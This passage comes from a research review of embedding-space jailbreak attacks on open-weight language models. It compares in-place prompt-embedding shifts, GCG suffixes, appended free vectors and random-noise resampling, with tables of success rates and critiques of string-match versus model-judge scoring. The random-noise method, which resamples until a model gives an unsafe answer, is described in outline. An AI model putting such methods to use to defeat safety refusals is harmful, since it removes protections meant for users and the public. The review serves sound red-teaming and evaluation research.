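| Llama-3.2-3B | 88% / 76% | 83% / 18% | 48% / 23% | 58% / 15% |

On this benchmark, the in-place attack had the highest judge score on every model. It also scored highest on 320 requests from HarmBench, though its scores there were lower, at 37.5% to 50.0%. It failed against all four models on 36.2% of the HarmBench requests.

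The comparison doesn't show that shifting a prompt's embeddings works better than appending vectors. The in-place attack had up to four attempts with different target outputs, while the others had one. After the first attempt, its string-match rate was 48% on Vicuna and 22% on Llama-2, below both GCG and the appended vectors. Li, Fung and colleagues report per-attempt rates only by string match, so the judge score after the first attempt is unknown. Their version of the appended-vector attack may also have been weak. Schwinn and colleagues had reported 100% success on every model, though they counted an attack as successful if any one of several answers was.

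The main comparison also has no row for the unperturbed prompts, so a reader can't tell how many requests a model would have answered without the attack. This matters most for a weakly trained model such as Vicuna.

### String matches and model judges

The two scoring methods rank the attacks differently. GCG had the highest success rate on Vicuna by string match, at 81%, but its rate by the judges' score was only 29%, far behind the in-place attack.

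Li, Fung and colleagues read some of the answers on which the two methods disagreed. Many that passed the string match were useless. Some repeated one word hundreds of times, and others turned the request into a film script. One model refused in Chinese, which an English word list can't detect. Another answered a request for a bomb with a list of flour, water and baking powder. Across both benchmarks, both judges rejected answers that had passed the string match in 32.7% of cases for appended vectors, 32.0% for GCG and 19.0% for the in-place attack.

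The string match also often classed harmful answers as refusals, because an answer fails if it ends with a warning or contains a word such as "illegal". For the in-place attack, the string match classed an answer as a refusal while both judges called it harmful in 21.8% of cases, compared with 8.0% for GCG. The error rate therefore depends on the attack, so no single correction factor would make old string-match results comparable with judge scores. This problem may also explain why Schwinn and colleagues' attacks mostly failed on the twelve instructions containing "legal".

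The two judges agreed on 88.0% of answers, and using either judge alone gave the same ranking of the attacks. The judges could still make the same mistakes, and the human audit in *A Coin Flip for Safety* gives reason to suspect that they do.

### Random noise without gradients

Dubey, Chatziafratis and colleagues reported in *Jailbreaking Open-Weight LLMs via Random Embedding Perturbations* (October 2026) that an attacker may not need gradients. They added random noise to a prompt's embeddings, let the model answer, and tried again with new noise until one answer was unsafe. They used no target output and no optimisation for individual prompts. The attacker only needs to be able to alter the vectors that enter the model.

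They tested six models on the 100 prompts of JailbreakBench and compared the noise with five other attacks. Two of these add a suffix, made of either tokens or free vectors, and three alter the model's internal activations or weights. The table gives the share of prompts for which at least one answer was unsafe. All columns except the last allow 20 runs per prompt.

| Model | No attack | Appended vectors | Best of the five other attacks | Noise, 20 runs | Noise, all runs |
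|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8% | 58% | 92% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 13% | 95% | 96% | 93% | 100% |
| Phi-4-mini | 16% | 75% | 96% | 100% | 100% |
| GLM-4-9B | 56% | 88% | 93% | 100% | 100% |
| SmolLM3-3B | 97% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Mistral-7B | 99% | 70% | 95% | 100% | 100% |

The most striking result is for Llama-3.1-8B, where the share of prompts that got an unsafe answer rose from 8% to 100%. Repeated attempts cannot explain the rise, because the baseline had the same number of runs and the same random sampling of tokens. SmolLM3 and Mistral also reached 100%, but they gave unsafe answers to nearly every prompt without any attack, so their results are little evidence that the attack works.

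On Qwen2.5-1.5B, noise needed up to 160 runs for some prompts. When limited to 20 runs like the other attacks, it reached 93%, and three of those attacks did better. If each answer has a 1% chance of being unsafe, the chance of at least one unsafe answer rises from 18% in 20 runs to 80% in 160. Dubey and colleagues state that more runs did not help the other attacks, because repeated runs usually gave the same kind of response.

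The researchers used Claude Opus 4.6 rather than string matching to sort the answers into safe, unsafe and degenerate, and they checked every answer it marked unsafe. Their definition of unsafe is broad, however, and includes partial answers and loops that repeat harmful content. The paper lists eight cases in which only noise succeeded, and seven are requests for personalised medical or investment advice. It also mentions requests involving harassment and violence for which the other attacks could not elicit answers.

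The researchers chose a noise level for each model by testing several on a small sample of unsafe prompts. As the noise increased, the share of unsafe answers rose to a peak and then fell, while more answers became degenerate. Yuan and colleagues had seen a similar pattern when they shifted embeddings in Llama-2.

At the chosen levels, the noise was between 6% and 240% as long as the prompt's embedding, and more than twice as long on three of the six models. These ratios are approximate and include the padding that fills the rest of the context window, so the ratios for the words alone may differ.

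### Why unchanged text does not mean a small change

A model can still interpret a prompt correctly under noise longer than the prompt's embedding, because random noise in thousands of dimensions is nearly at right angles to any particular direction. Suppose again that a vocabulary has 32,000 embeddings of length 1, pointing in random directions in 4,096 dimensions. If the attacker adds noise of length 2.4 to one of them, the noisy embedding's dot product with the original is still about 1. Its largest dot product with any other token's embedding is only about 0.16, so cosine similarity still selects the original token.

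Real embeddings are not random, and the noise could swap two nearly identical tokens. But the calculation shows that recovering the original text is only weak evidence that a perturbation is small. Li, Fung and colleagues rely on this evidence and do not report a norm. Given their size and number, the optimisation steps could move a coordinate in Llama-2 by roughly twice its typical spread. The perturbation could therefore be as long as the embedding, although the penalty and changes in the gradient's sign may have kept it much shorter.

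Perturbations can also be far smaller than this test requires. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* reports that 90% of tokens in BERT-tiny are at least 0.072 from their nearest neighbour in $\ell_\infty$ distance. Every coordinate of such a token's embedding could move by just under 0.036 without changing which token is nearest by that measure. This is at least 18 times the largest radius the paper considers.

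A perturbation's effect on the model also depends heavily on its direction. To a first approximation, a random perturbation in 4,096 dimensions typically changes the loss by $1/64$ as much as one of the same length along the gradient. Noise of length 2.4 would then have about the same effect as an optimised perturbation of length 0.04, which is slightly less than the smallest radius Xhonneux and colleagues used in training. The approximation is unreliable at a length of 2.4, but it may explain why a model could still work with so much noise and why an attacker may need several tries.

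### Filters, chat windows and the allowed region

In both 2026 attacks, a text filter receives only the original prompt. Li, Fung and colleagues point out that defences that look for strange suffixes may therefore miss the attack. But the original prompt contains the request in plain words, so a filter that blocks requests by topic could still catch it. Xu and colleagues' input is harder to filter because it consists only of free vectors, with no written request.

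Hiding the perturbation is of little use to someone attacking their own copy of a model, since there is no one to hide it from. It matters more if the attacker controls software between a user and the model. The attacker also can't paste the attack into a chat window, because converting the perturbed vectors to text gives back the original prompt. The chat application will look up the ordinary embeddings for that prompt, and the model may well refuse it.

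Success within a small ball around a prompt would show that the model's refusal of that request is fragile, because the model still receives the request and answers it after a slight change in the vectors. An attack that succeeds in a wide box around the vocabulary mean shows only that some vectors, possibly far from any text, make the target output likely. The target output names the topic, so Xu and colleagues' vectors may not encode a request at all.

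Establishing the first kind of fragility would require success rates at several distances, measured in embedding lengths, and neither 2026 paper reports these for optimised perturbations. Random noise can make Llama-3.1-8B's refusals fail without a deliberate search, but this result doesn't show how small a perturbation can cause the failure.

If a model withstands every attack within a region, that result covers every text made of tokens inside the region. The wide box is therefore more informative than a small ball that contains no other token, which covers only the prompt itself.
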